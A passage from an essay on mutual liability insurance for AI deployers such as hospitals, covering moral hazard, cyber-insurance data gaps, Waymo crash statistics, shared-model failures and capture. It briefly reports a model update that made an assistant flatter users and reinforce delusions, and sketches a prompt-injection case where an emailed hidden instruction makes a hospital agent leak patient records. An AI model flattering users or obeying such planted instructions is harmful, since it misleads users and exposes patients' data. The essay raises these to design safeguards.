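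The mutual could also use its members' buying power to make AI suppliers accept more liability. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) already forbids one AI company, Nolla, to use its terms for users to limit its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm from its AI's output. A rule for hospitals could likewise forbid them to buy AI from suppliers that cap their liability at a year's fees. A single hospital would have little chance of negotiating that cap away, but few medical suppliers could afford to lose all 600 hospitals.

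A promise to pay is worth little if the supplier has no money. Trout and Stetler's proposals for compulsory developer insurance wouldn't solve this, because a company that makes X-ray software is unlikely to be a frontier developer. The mutual could require suppliers to carry their own insurance. Armilla's $25 million limit, for instance, would be enough for the 30 patients here if the policy applied.

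## Would shared insurance make deployers less careful?

Insurance would probably make some deployers less careful and others more careful. The net effect depends on how well the mutual's safety work offsets moral hazard and on how much each deployer had to fear from liability before it joined.

Liability insurance can both help and hinder the aims of accident law, as Abraham explains in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*. An insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay a victim in full, but may worry less about having to pay.

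### A poor clinic and a rich hospital

Suppose a small clinic and a large hospital do the same amount of work with the same X-ray model. Each has a 2% chance per year of an error that does a patient €2 million of harm. Each could take three precautions, and each precaution would cut that chance by half a percentage point. A precaution therefore prevents an average of €10,000 of harm a year (0.5% of €2 million). Each precaution costs less than that, so both deployers should take all three.

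The clinic is judgment-proof because it owns only €200,000 and can't lose more than that. Each precaution therefore saves it half a percent of €200,000, or €1,000. The hospital could pay the full damages, so each precaution saves it €10,000.

Now suppose both join a mutual that covers the whole loss. Its inspectors can't check the precautions perfectly, so the mutual lowers the premium by only €4,000 for each one.

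| Precaution | Cost per year | Clinic without insurance | Hospital without insurance | Either one in the mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Own saving from each* | | *€1,000* | *€10,000* | *€4,000* |
| Checking that the model suits the patient | €800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular tests on past images | €3,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second reading of doubtful images | €7,000 | No | Yes | No |
| **Expected harm per year** | | **€30,000** | **€10,000** | **€20,000** |

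Insurance makes the clinic more careful and the hospital less careful. The two effects cancel out, so total harm stays at €40,000 a year. In a sector with more of these clinics than hospitals, insurance would reduce harm. It would also help the clinic's injured patients, who could collect only a tenth of their damages without it.

More generally, suppose a precaution costs *c* and prevents *h* of harm in an average year. It is worthwhile if *c* < *h*. An uninsured deployer that could pay a share *a* of the damages will take the precaution if *c* < *a* × *h*. An insured deployer will take it if *c* < *r* × *h*, where *r* is the share of the prevented harm that it gets back through lower premiums. Insurance therefore makes a deployer more careful if *r* is greater than *a*. Here *r* is 0.4, while *a* is 0.1 for the clinic and 1 for the hospital.

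A prevention rule can improve on this result. If the mutual requires the second reading and both members comply, each member's expected harm falls to €10,000, even though the discount alone would not persuade either of them to adopt it.

Trout argues that insurance can have a net regulatory effect only if something was already making firms too careless. Lack of money is the standard example, but overconfidence can also make firms careless. A hospital director who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are will also take too little care. A premium based on the true risk could correct that, whatever the director believes.

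Evidence on pollution suggests that insurance can make firms more or less careful, depending on the harm it covers. According to Trout, studies have found strong evidence that firms with too little money to pay for environmental damage take less care, and research on drilling suggests that compulsory insurance can help. (In theory, a firm close to bankruptcy might spend too much on safety, because the money would otherwise go to victims. Trout expects this to matter little when accidents are rare.) Insurance seems to reduce disasters such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. But insurance against frequent, minor pollution has at best a weak benefit and sometimes seems to make pollution worse. This is a problem for a deployer mutual, because most of the mistakes it covered would be much smaller than an oil spill.

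### Do insurers make good regulators?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they say insurers have better information and a stronger reason to avoid mistakes. An insurer loses money if it sets its premiums badly, while an agency doesn't pay for the accidents its bad rules allow. Once an insurer has collected a premium, it also keeps more of that money if fewer accidents happen.

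Governments usually require the same precautions from everyone. An insurer can instead offer a discount for each precaution, so that customers who can take it cheaply do so and the rest pay higher premiums. This works well only if the discount is about right. In the example, the second reading is worth €10,000 to patients, but nobody does it for a discount of €4,000.

Ben-Shahar and Logue also think insurers can encourage precautions that benefit other people. They give the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. It also deters theft of other people's cars, which benefits an insurer that covers many cars but not the owner who installs it. Insurers often give a 20% discount for installing one. A hospital that reports a fault in a widely used AI model is in a similar position, since other hospitals get most of the benefit. A mutual that insured them all would have good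 reason to reward the report.

Abraham and another insurance law scholar, Daniel Schwarcz, are much more sceptical. They say that insurance makes customers less careful, and that most of what insurers do about safety, such as deductibles, inspections and risk-based premiums, undoes part of that effect. They doubt that insurers often make customers more careful than they would be without insurance. They also think competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to teach a factory to work more safely, a rival that paid nothing can offer the factory a lower premium.

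Sceptics can point to cyber insurance. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report that cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires that often miss how well a customer has set up its safeguards. Insurers base most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that spends more on security may not get a lower premium. They could check more thoroughly, but they worry that customers would leave for a less intrusive competitor. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some controls that every customer should have.

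The two sides partly answer different questions. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with agencies and courts, while Abraham and Schwarcz compare insured firms with uninsured ones. An insurer might inspect better than an agency and still leave its customers less careful than they would be without insurance.

Whether a mutual would make AI deployers less careful depends on what cover they have now. A large hospital may well have silent cover from an insurer that has never asked about its AI. It already has the moral hazard without the inspections, so joining a mutual would add safety work and little new carelessness. Abraham and Schwarcz's objection is stronger for solvent deployers whose insurers have excluded AI, because those deployers now pay for their own mistakes.

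### Why a mutual might do better, and why its members might not

Trout notes that mutuals are less controversial as regulators than other insurers, and nearly all the best-known successes involve them. When a mutual prevents accidents, the savings go to its policyholders rather than to separate shareholders. Members also understand each other's work, so they may recognise a bad excuse that an outsider would accept. If a mutual is compulsory for a whole sector, it also can't lose the members it has made safer to a rival.

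But these savings go to the members as a group. The city hospital in the 600-member mutual described earlier has 300,000 of the mutual's 40 million units, or 0.75%. If it causes a €400,000 claim, its premium rises by only €3,000 unless the mutual adds a surcharge. The same dilution weakens the BGs' premiums.

It also weakens members' reasons to watch each other. The rural hospital would pay €250 of that claim. If its doctors hear that a neighbouring hospital has stopped testing its model, they could report it, but they might lose a good working relationship to save their employer €250. Nuclear executives put real pressure on each other, but there are far fewer of them and they have much more to lose.

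The mutual could create some of that pressure by putting hospitals into groups of 20 that inspect each other and share the first €100,000 of every claim equally. Each hospital would then pay about €5,000 towards another member's serious mistake, which might be enough to make hospitals question each other's practices. A small group could also agree to keep quiet about each other's mistakes, so the mutual would still need its own inspectors.

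Sharing costs without any safety work would be much worse. Trout expects the most moral hazard from national compensation funds such as the American one for oil spills, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. A mutual that charged hospitals a flat price per case and never inspected them would have the same weakness.

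### Preventing harm or preventing lawsuits

In the example of the clinic and the hospital, every injured patient won damages. In reality, many would never learn that a model had made a mistake, or couldn't prove that anyone was careless. If only one patient in four won, each precaution would save the hospital €2,500 without insurance and €1,000 with it.

Liability insurance can cover claims that a deployer can't afford to pay, but neither the deployer nor the insurer pays claims that patients never win. Comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, object that insurance without liability is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

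A liability insurer can also save money by making claims harder to win. In *Legal Intermediaries*, Talesh (2015) studied insurance that covers American employers against claims of discrimination, harassment and unfair dismissal. He attended four industry conferences, interviewed 29 people there, and read insurers' policies and manuals. Some of the insurers' advice to employers could make workplaces fairer, but some mainly made employers easier to defend in court.

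Many employers give struggling employees a written plan for improving their work before considering dismissal. Conference speakers, for example, discouraged this, especially if the employee had previously complained, because a jury might see the plan as a pretext for firing them. After the US Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a supervisor in harassment cases in 2013, advisers suggested that employers have fewer supervisors and avoid sending many employees to training that might make them look like supervisors. One speaker reassured employers that the insurance would cover bullying claims.

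Talesh documented what the insurance industry told employers, but he had no data on whether they followed this advice or whether discrimination rose or fell.

Lawyers often run the response to a cyberattack. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, found that the lawyers' efforts to keep investigators' findings confidential can make the client less secure in the long run. Trout adds that lawyers provided by insurers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. The company is then safer from lawsuits but may not learn how to prevent the next attack.

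A deployer mutual could easily develop the same habits. It might advise hospitals not to test their models, because a bad result could help a patient in court, or to delete their logs as soon as the law allowed. Mutual ownership doesn't solve this problem. Mill owners insured their own buildings, but a hospital mutual is owned by the hospitals that patients would sue, and they save money whether the mutual prevents an injury or defeats the patient's claim.

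Trout's remedies are clearer liability and a duty to report incidents. He says that when laws required companies to disclose data breaches, insurers and their customers had less opportunity to hide bad news, and they put more effort into preventing harm.

### Would no-fault cover help?

No-fault cover would give a hospital less reason to avoid testing its model, because a patient would gain nothing by using a bad test result to prove carelessness.

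Ben-Shahar and Logue worry that no-fault car insurance may make drivers less careful. In American states that have it, injured drivers mainly claim from their own insurers, so a bad driver's insurer avoids much of the cost of harm to others. Workers' compensation and a no-fault hospital mutual differ because they leave that cost with the side that caused the harm. Even for cars, according to Trout, a large body of research comparing states has found no conclusive evidence that no-fault insurance increases accidents.

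The greater danger is that hospitals would hide their mistakes. A hospital that admits a mistake under ordinary liability can still argue that it took reasonable care, but no-fault cover removes that defence. Admitting a mistake therefore usually costs the hospital money if payments lead to surcharges.

AI mistakes are also easy to hide. A worker who loses a finger knows it, but a patient may know only that doctors found a tumour late. Only the hospital may be able to see from its logs that the model marked an earlier image as clear. Construction firms leave many injuries out of their records even when the workers know about them, so hospitals could probably leave out a larger share of AI mistakes.

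Suppose a mistake costs the mutual €100,000 and the hospital must pay a surcharge of 60% of that amount, so reporting the mistake costs the hospital €60,000. If the mutual discovers one hidden mistake in ten, it would have to add a fine of more than €540,000 to the surcharge to make hiding a mistake more expensive, on average, than reporting it. If it discovers half, a fine above €60,000 is enough. Both fines are far above the maximum a BG can impose.

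The mutual would therefore do better to look for hidden mistakes than to rely on enormous fines. It could take a random sample of images that a model marked as clear and check which of the patients later had cancer. It could also waive the surcharge when a hospital reports a mistake promptly, and charge more when its inspectors find a broken rule.

### Deductibles, surcharges and refusing to pay

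A deductible is the part of each claim that the policyholder pays. With a €20,000 deductible, a hospital would pay all of a €15,000 claim but only 1% of a €2 million one. In the earlier example, this deductible would add just €100 a year to what each precaution saves. A deductible discourages small, frequent mistakes but does little to discourage the rare, serious ones for which members most need insurance.

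Abraham and Schwarcz say that a deductible is just the absence of insurance, not a way of controlling moral hazard. Trout thinks they have a point, but argues that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests. Some of his evidence comes from an American experiment on health insurance, but a hospital deciding how to use AI may not behave like a patient deciding whether to see a doctor.

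Surcharges based on past claims can arrive too late. A patient might discover a missed tumour years later. By then the hospital may have new managers and a different model, and a small clinic may have closed. Trout describes the same problem with asbestos, where claims came decades after the exposure. Deductibles don't help either if the firm that caused the harm no longer exists.

Surcharges and discounts based on current behaviour avoid the delay. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average and became 30% safer. Insurers could use hospitals' AI logs in the same way, although hospitals that have to accept monitoring may respond less than drivers who volunteered.

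An insurer can also refuse to pay. In their Cato article, Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that insurers often trust customers' applications and investigate only when a customer makes a claim. If the customer lied about something important, the insurer cancels the policy and pays nothing. This costs much less than checking every customer and still gives them all a reason to be honest. A hospital that falsely claimed to test its model every month could have to pay €2 million itself.

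But the injured patient would then get only what the hospital could afford, which for the clinic would be a tenth of the damages. The mutual should therefore pay the patient first and recover the money from the member. The threat of recovery would deter a solvent hospital but would not deter the clinic much, because the clinic still couldn't lose more than €200,000. For members like the clinic, the mutual has to act before anyone gets hurt, through premiums, inspections and orders to stop using a system.

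### Expelling members and making them join

A voluntary mutual can threaten to expel careless members, and the threat is strong if they can't do business without its cover. But it needs good grounds to expel them. Trout notes that insurers in the United States are exempt from much of federal competition law but not from its ban on boycotts, so a mutual there couldn't exclude companies arbitrarily.

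Expulsion makes little sense if membership is compulsory. If an expelled hospital could go on using AI, its patients would be as unprotected as if the mutual had suspended its cover. If the law stopped the hospital from using AI, expulsion would amount to a ban, which the mutual could impose without cancelling the cover for past mistakes.

Such a ban is easier to use against a hospital than against most BG members, because a hospital that may not use its X-ray model can go back to having radiologists read every image. A ban on working on roofs would leave a roofer with no business. The threat of a ban will become less credible if hospitals rely more on AI and employ fewer radiologists.

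Making membership voluntary would bring back adverse selection. Suppose three hospitals have expected claims of €10,000, €20,000 and €60,000 a year, and the mutual can't tell them apart. It charges each of them the average, €30,000. If hospitals will pay up to 60% more than their own expected claims, the safest one will pay at most €16,000, so it leaves. The average for the other two is €40,000, but the middle one will pay at most €32,000. It leaves too, and only the most dangerous hospital remains.

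A good risk tariff would keep more of the safe hospitals in the mutual, but even a perfect one would not attract the judgment-proof clinic. As a member, the clinic would spend €3,800 a year on two precautions and €20,000 on a fair premium. Outside the mutual, it would spend €800 a year on one precaution and pay an average of €3,000 in damages. Joining would therefore cost it €20,000 a year more than staying out.

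For the large hospital, joining would cost only about €3,000 a year more than paying for its own precautions and damages. It might well pay that to avoid the risk of a €2 million bill. If membership is voluntary, the hospital could therefore join and become less careful, while the clinic stays out even though joining would have made it more careful.

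## Could a mutual know enough to write AI rules and pay for shared failures?

A compulsory mutual could probably learn enough to write sensible rules about how its members use AI, but it couldn't pay alone for a large failure of a model that most of them share. Cyber insurers have struggled with both tasks for more than twenty years.

### What cyber insurers didn't learn

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), officials hoped insurers would learn from their claims which safeguards stopped attacks, then offer discounts to customers that adopted them. They also hoped insurers would update their requirements at every annual renewal, while a government might need years to change one regulation.

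The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff think it did little for security, partly because insurers lacked data. American firms had to report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, and they had good reasons to keep quiet. Insurers therefore began by covering data breaches, for which they had some figures. They later added ransomware, in which attackers lock a firm's data and demand payment. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

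Insurers also had trouble finding out which safeguards worked. Many required multi-factor authentication, where a password alone isn't enough to log in. A firm could truthfully say it used this and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Even the insurers' claims files often didn't record which safeguards a firm had when it was attacked, partly because lawyers didn't want this in writing.

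Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be at least as difficult. If a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. They make an exception for accidents that are frequent and hard to hide, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the market as a whole quite well, even if they price individual customers badly. The 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Property insurers bore part of the $3 billion, however, so the comparison makes cyber insurers look better than they should. Trout blames the later ransomware losses largely on the pandemic, when staff worked from home on poorly protected computers.

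None of this shows that customers became safer, because an insurer can stay profitable by charging more. Trout's better argument is that specialised insurers can be effective at reducing losses. Even Abraham and Schwarcz, who doubt that insurers usually make good regulators, accept this. The nuclear insurer ANI, for example, has engineers on its permanent staff and inspects plants regularly.

Some evidence suggests similar differences among cyber insurers. Trout and colleagues compare the share of premiums that the 20 largest American groups paid out in claims. The gap between the best and worst quarter of these groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware was spreading. They also cite a German survey in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. But the best insurers may have picked safer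 customers, and the German firms that bought insurance may already have been more careful.

Unlike a cyber insurer, a compulsory mutual couldn't lose members to a rival that asked fewer questions. It could require a full report of every serious failure and record which safeguards were working at the time, though it would still have to know which questions to ask.

### What Waymo can measure

To write good rules, a mutual needs reports of what went wrong and a measure of how much its members use AI, which insurers call exposure. It also needs evidence that a precaution prevents harm.

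Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has unusually good exposure data. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In an earlier update, it estimated that its cars had had 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have, including 47 fewer that killed or seriously injured someone.

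Outsiders can check claims like this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with 222 billion miles driven by humans. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, a rate 68% below the human one. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. Chance could easily account for a difference of 15 or so when the count is as small as 64, but it could not easily account for a difference of 136.

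The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and only 35% below it in San Francisco. An insurer that gave Waymo the same discount everywhere would charge too little in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% above the human rate, but it had driven too few miles there for a reliable comparison.

Few other deployers can make such a comparison, as the table shows.

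| Use of AI | Measure of exposure | Does anyone notice a failure? | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Miles | Usually at once | Human drivers on the same roads |
| Bank's check for card fraud | Payments | Often, when a customer complains | The bank's previous system |
| Hospital's X-ray model | Images | Sometimes, months or years later | Radiologists, if someone has measured their errors |
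| Employer's screening of applicants | Applications | Rarely, because rejected applicants never start work | Human recruiters, whose errors are also hard to see |
| Office agent with many tasks | Perhaps tasks, but they differ greatly | Sometimes | Often nothing |

Banks come closest to having the data a mutual would need. A hospital can count its images as easily as Waymo counts miles, but it has to look for missed tumours before it can count them. Failures by AI agents can be even harder to count, because an agent that has gone wrong may keep producing plausible answers instead of crashing.

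Counting AI incidents without accounting for usage can make AI seem more dangerous to use even as incidents per use fall. An AIUC analysis included in a report by Trout and colleagues suggests that public AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. The figures are rough because they rely on public reports and combine very different kinds of failure, and they come from a company that sells AI insurance.

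Voluntary reports can help a mutual, but they won't give it what it needs. NASA runs an anonymous reporting system for aviation that Trout and colleagues consider highly effective, and CSIS wants a federal AI database modelled on it. The EU AI Act requires serious incidents with high-risk systems to be reported, but much of that information will go only to the authorities. Even for driverless cars, the federal monitoring system needs improvement, according to Safe Home Alabama's (2026) summary of the IIHS study.

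A deployer mutual could ask for more detail than a public database would collect. Useful reports would give the model's version, the task, what the staff did with the output, the harm and its cost. They would also cover near misses, such as a wrong prescription that a pharmacist caught, because near misses are far more common than injuries.

### Finding out whether a rule works

The Closed Claims Project is an encouraging precedent. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the practices it recommended. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that many experts consider the project a major cause. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

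A mutual could create a comparison group by introducing a rule at some of its members first. Suppose the hospital mutual's members use AI for second opinions on 10 million cases a year, and one in 100,000 leads to a payment. The mutual can expect about 100 payments a year. The city hospital, with 100,000 such cases, can expect one, so it could learn almost nothing from its own claims.

The mutual picks half of the hospitals at random and requires them to test each new version of their model on past images. If the tests prevent half of the payments, the mutual will make about 25 payments a year for these hospitals and about 50 for the others, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If the tests prevent only a tenth of the payments, the numbers will be about 45 and 50, and the mutual might need decades to be confident of the difference.

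The mutual would do better to count errors than payments. If radiologists check a random sample of images at every hospital, it will find many more misses than patients ever claim for, and sooner.

### When past losses mislead

The Imperial Insurance Office required BGs to base their tariffs on all their past accidents, so some tariffs were out of date from the start. Guinnane and Streb give the example of iron and steel, where the BGs recorded 5.8 serious accidents per 1,000 workers before 1909 and 4.7 in 1910. A BG that revised its tariff after 1909 still had to include the earlier, more dangerous years.

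An engineering BG openly disobeyed the Office in 1896 by proposing a tariff based on only three years of accidents. It explained that its new safety rules had made older figures a poor guide. In 1913 it left out the earliest years again, and enclosed calculations to show how misleading the Office's method was.

For steam engines and lathes, three years was a sensible compromise between having enough accidents to count and keeping the data recent. Three years may be far too long for AI. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without help has been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. A patient might file a claim over a missed tumour two years after the scan, by which time the hospital has replaced the model several times.

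Old data could make premiums too high or too low, because the rate of incidents per use seems to be falling while the worst incidents have become more serious. In 2022 a typical story was an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing developers over deaths.

A mutual can keep the parts of its data that age slowly. Trout and colleagues propose a formula whose core is:

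expected loss = exposure × chance of failure × cost of a failure

The cost of a missed tumour depends on the patient, the treatment and the courts, so old claims are a good guide to it, even those that didn't involve AI. The mutual can get exposure from this year's records. Only the chance of failure changes with each version of the model, and the mutual can estimate that by testing the current version. If the city hospital's new model misses half as many tumours on a fair test, the mutual can provisionally lower the class figure without waiting for claims.

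Tests also have weaknesses. A supplier might train its model on images like those in the test, and no affordable test will catch a mistake that happens once in 100,000 cases. For rare failures, the mutual would have to rely on engineers' judgement, which can be surprisingly accurate. Early nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated once in every 20,000 years. But reactors change much more slowly than AI models, so nuclear engineers had more time to study them.

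### Who could inspect AI use?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most insurers have the technical staff to assess AI systems. A compulsory mutual would also struggle to hire such staff, because it would have to compete with AI developers for them.

It wouldn't need many of them if it chose its rules well. One candidate is the "rule of two", which Trout and colleagues mention as good practice. An agent may do at most two of these things:

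- read material from outsiders
- see private data
- send messages outside or make important changes.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent reads incoming emails, looks up patients' records and sends replies. An attacker could email it a hidden instruction to send back someone else's records. If the agent can only draft replies, a clerk who reads each draft before sending it will stop the attack. An inspector can check the agent's permissions in a few minutes without knowing how the model works.

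Specialists would handle the harder tests. In red teaming, testers attack a system to see how badly it can fail. In chaos testing, they feed a false result into a team of agents and watch whether the agents catch it or pass it on. The mutual could run these tests on the systems that many members share, and leave individual hospitals to its ordinary inspectors.

Nuclear utilities lend staff to their institute, and Trout suggests that AI developers could lend engineers to their own mutual. A hospital mutual could borrow radiologists, who know what a bad image looks like and how colleagues behave at the end of a long shift. But few people at its member hospitals would be able to analyze how a model works. The mutual could hire outside testers, but it should choose and pay them itself so that they don't depend on the hospitals they test.

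Germany's accident insurers already have some relevant expertise. DGUV has a research institute for occupational safety, IFA, whose work includes the safety of machines that use AI, and BG BAU has used a model to choose which firms to advise. But their job is to protect people at work, and expertise in whether a robot will hit a worker doesn't necessarily extend to whether a model will miss a tumour.

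### What only developers know

A mutual could find out which AI systems its members run, and what they use them for, by requiring them to keep a register. Its members do not have some of the other important information.

A model supplier can see which version each customer uses, whether the customer has switched off a safety filter, how often the filter blocks something, and which actions an agent takes. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get this data directly from suppliers, much as car insurers get driving data from a device in the car. The mutual would need counts and settings rather than patients' records, which should make sharing easier.

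The developer also knows what it trained the model on, which of its own tests the model failed, and what it plans to change next month. It hears complaints from customers in other countries and sectors. A bank in Canada might report a fault in a general-purpose model weeks before any hospital in the mutual notices it.

A mutual could forbid members to buy from suppliers that won't give notice of changes and share their test results. That might persuade a company that sells only medical software. But a large developer with millions of customers could ignore 600 hospitals, so the mutual would probably need a law that obliges developers to answer its questions. Even then, a developer may not know why its model made a particular mistake, because researchers still disagree about how far they can trust the tools for examining a model's inner workings.

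### When one model fails for everyone

Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and that three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. A fault at one supplier could therefore affect a large share of a mutual's members, though specialised X-ray software may depend less on these suppliers than the agents that write a hospital's letters do.

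Suppose a mutual has 1,000 members, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs €100,000. The failures could be independent, or all the members could use the same model, which has a 1% chance per year of failing for everyone at once.

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | €1 million | €1 million |
| Chance of a year with no losses | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
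| Cost in a typical year | €0.4 million to €1.6 million | Nothing |
| Cost in a one-in-a-thousand year | €2.1 million | €100 million |

The average is the same, so a mutual that looked only at that would charge both groups €1,000 per member. The first group could cover its losses with that and a modest reserve. The second would look very safe for years, and its members might ask why they were paying at all.

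Using different models reduces the loss from each shared failure. If the members divide equally among ten models, and each model independently has a 1% chance of failing each year, the average annual cost is still €1 million. But a single failure costs €10 million instead of €100 million, and two in the same year would happen only about once in 230 years. The mutual could encourage this by charging more for the most widely used models. However, it would then have only a tenth as much data on each model, and it would gain little if the ten products all relied on the same underlying model.

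Losses would reach €100 million only if nobody stopped the fault. If they built up evenly over a year, switching the model off after four weeks would limit them to about €8 million. Developers sometimes act quickly. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to make it more agreeable, found that it had started flattering users and reinforcing their delusions, and reversed the change about a week later.

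A mutual could notice some faults before the supplier does. Suppose an X-ray model misses 5% of tumours and an update raises this to 9%. A hospital that sees ten patients with tumours in a week would expect about half a miss before the update and about one after it, a change too small to detect. Across 600 such hospitals, weekly misses would rise from about 300 to 540. The mutual would see this rise only if radiologists also read the images and record their disagreements with the model. At hospitals where the model clears images alone, the extra misses might stay hidden for years.

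The mutual could then order every member to stop using the model on the same day. The hospitals would need another way to read their images, so a rule could require each to keep a second model or enough radiologists on call. Many developers of AI products already keep a backup model from another supplier.

### Paying for a shared failure

If the fault does its full damage, the mutual has to pay €100 million. It can't realistically save that much in advance, because at €1 million a year it would need a century, and there is a 63% chance that the model would fail before then.

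The mutual could instead bill its members afterwards, as BGs do for their ordinary costs and shipping clubs do after a bad year. A single call of €100,000 per member would be the same as having no insurance. But the mutual could spread the cost by borrowing the money, paying the victims at once and collecting from members over ten years. At 4% interest, each member would pay about €12,300 a year. Lenders would trust a compulsory mutual to collect this, because its members can't leave and new ones have to join.

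Even so, some small members would close, and the others would have to cover the closed members' share. Members that had avoided the faulty model would have good reason to object to paying. The mutual could divide the call according to how much each member used the model, but then the members the fault had already hurt most would get the largest bills.

Reinsurers can pool a mutual's losses with risks from hurricanes, earthquakes and other countries. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. A reinsurer would be less help if it also covered banks, law firms and foreign hospitals that used the same model as the mutual's members, since one fault would bring claims from all of them. Current AI insurers mostly avoid this problem by excluding large failures at model suppliers and keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Catastrophe bonds could add a little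 capacity, but they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

Recovering the money from the developer would be difficult too. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI has only about $300 million of insurance. After a worldwide failure, the mutual would be one of thousands of claimants.

That leaves the state. American nuclear power again offers a model, with insurers paying roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry about $13 billion more, and the government potentially the rest. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI. For the mutual's €100 million, the layers might look like this:

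| Part of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First €5 million | The mutual's reserve |
| Next €20 million | Extra calls of €20,000 per member, spread over several years |
| Next €50 million | Reinsurers |
| Last €25 million | The state |

With a 1% chance of failure, the reinsurers' layer costs them €500,000 in an average year. If they charge three times that because they don't trust the estimate, each member pays €1,500. A fair fee for the state's layer would be €250 per member.

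The state should charge the mutual a fee for the backstop. According to Trout and colleagues, the American nuclear scheme has earned the government a small surplus, while the backstop for terrorism insurance is simply a subsidy, and there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. A free backstop for AI would also remove much of the mutual's reason to worry when all its members buy the same model. A fee that rose with the share of members using one model would give the mutual a reason to discourage that concentration.

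Waiting for a disaster before arranging any of this would be expensive. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers rushed to exclude terrorism, and building projects stopped because their bank loans required cover that no longer existed. Trout finds that insurers usually price a danger tolerably well once they recognise it, even with little data, and that the ruinous losses come from dangers they never considered. During the pandemic, for example, life insurers coped because they had planned for epidemics, but many property insurers learned in court that their policies covered businesses closed by lockdowns. A mutual should therefore decide in advance which shared failures it covers and estimate what each would cost, even if its first estimates are poor.

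## Who would control the mutual, and could its members capture it?

If the hospitals in a mutual elect its board, they control the body that writes their rules, inspects them and fines them. Capture, in which regulated firms control their own rule-maker, would then require no bribery or secret meetings, because the members would already own the rule-maker. The law can give seats to other people and have the state check the mutual's decisions, as Germany does. These safeguards work better against some kinds of capture than others.

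### Three ways to misuse a mutual

Members could agree on rules that are too weak. Suppose a rule on testing AI models would cost each of the mutual's 600 hospitals €20,000 a year, or €12 million in total, and would prevent €20 million of harm to patients. The rule is worthwhile, but if patients win compensation for only a quarter of that harm, the mutual saves only €5 million and its members end up €7 million worse off. They could then vote against the rule even if every hospital cares about safety.

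Large members could shift costs to small ones. The hospital group with an online clinic pays a basic premium of €780,000, mostly because its 50,000 AI prescriptions have a class figure of 10. If it is the only member in that class and persuades the board to cut the figure to 5, its premium falls by about €297,000 and the rural hospital's rises by €189. The group therefore has much more reason to lobby for the cut than the rural hospital has to oppose it.

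Existing members could also write rules that keep rivals out. A new clinic, for example, could not comply with the mutual's rule on local tests because it has no past images of its own. Established hospitals might defend the rule as a safety measure, some of them sincerely. The mutual could avoid the problem by lending new members a set of images.

Strictness alone doesn't show whether members have captured a mutual. A captured mutual may be lenient about what its members already do and very strict about what only a newcomer would do.

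### Votes and steamrollers

The 1884 law gave larger firms more votes in their BG. According to Guinnane and Streb, a firm with 20 insured workers had one vote, a firm with 1,000 had 18 and a firm with 10,000 had 108. A firm with 10,000 insured workers could therefore outvote 100 firms with 20 each.

The rule gave small firms more votes per worker, though. Five hundred workshops with 20 workers each had 500 votes, nearly five times as many as a single firm with the same 10,000 workers. But the large firm only had to send someone to the meeting, while the workshops had to attend and agree on how to vote. Guinnane and Streb suspect that large firms may have used their votes to overcharge small ones, but they could not test this because they did not have the BGs' internal records.

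A dispute over steamrollers shows how a BG could overcharge some of its members. The steamroller operators belonged to the iron BG of south-west Germany, where they fitted poorly and had little influence. In 1909 the BG proposed a class figure of 23 for them. Their accident record implied about 15, so they would have paid about 50% more than that record justified. They asked for 8.5, which was far too low, and the other members overwhelmingly rejected it. The operators appealed to the Imperial Insurance Office, which eventually persuaded the BG to accept 16.

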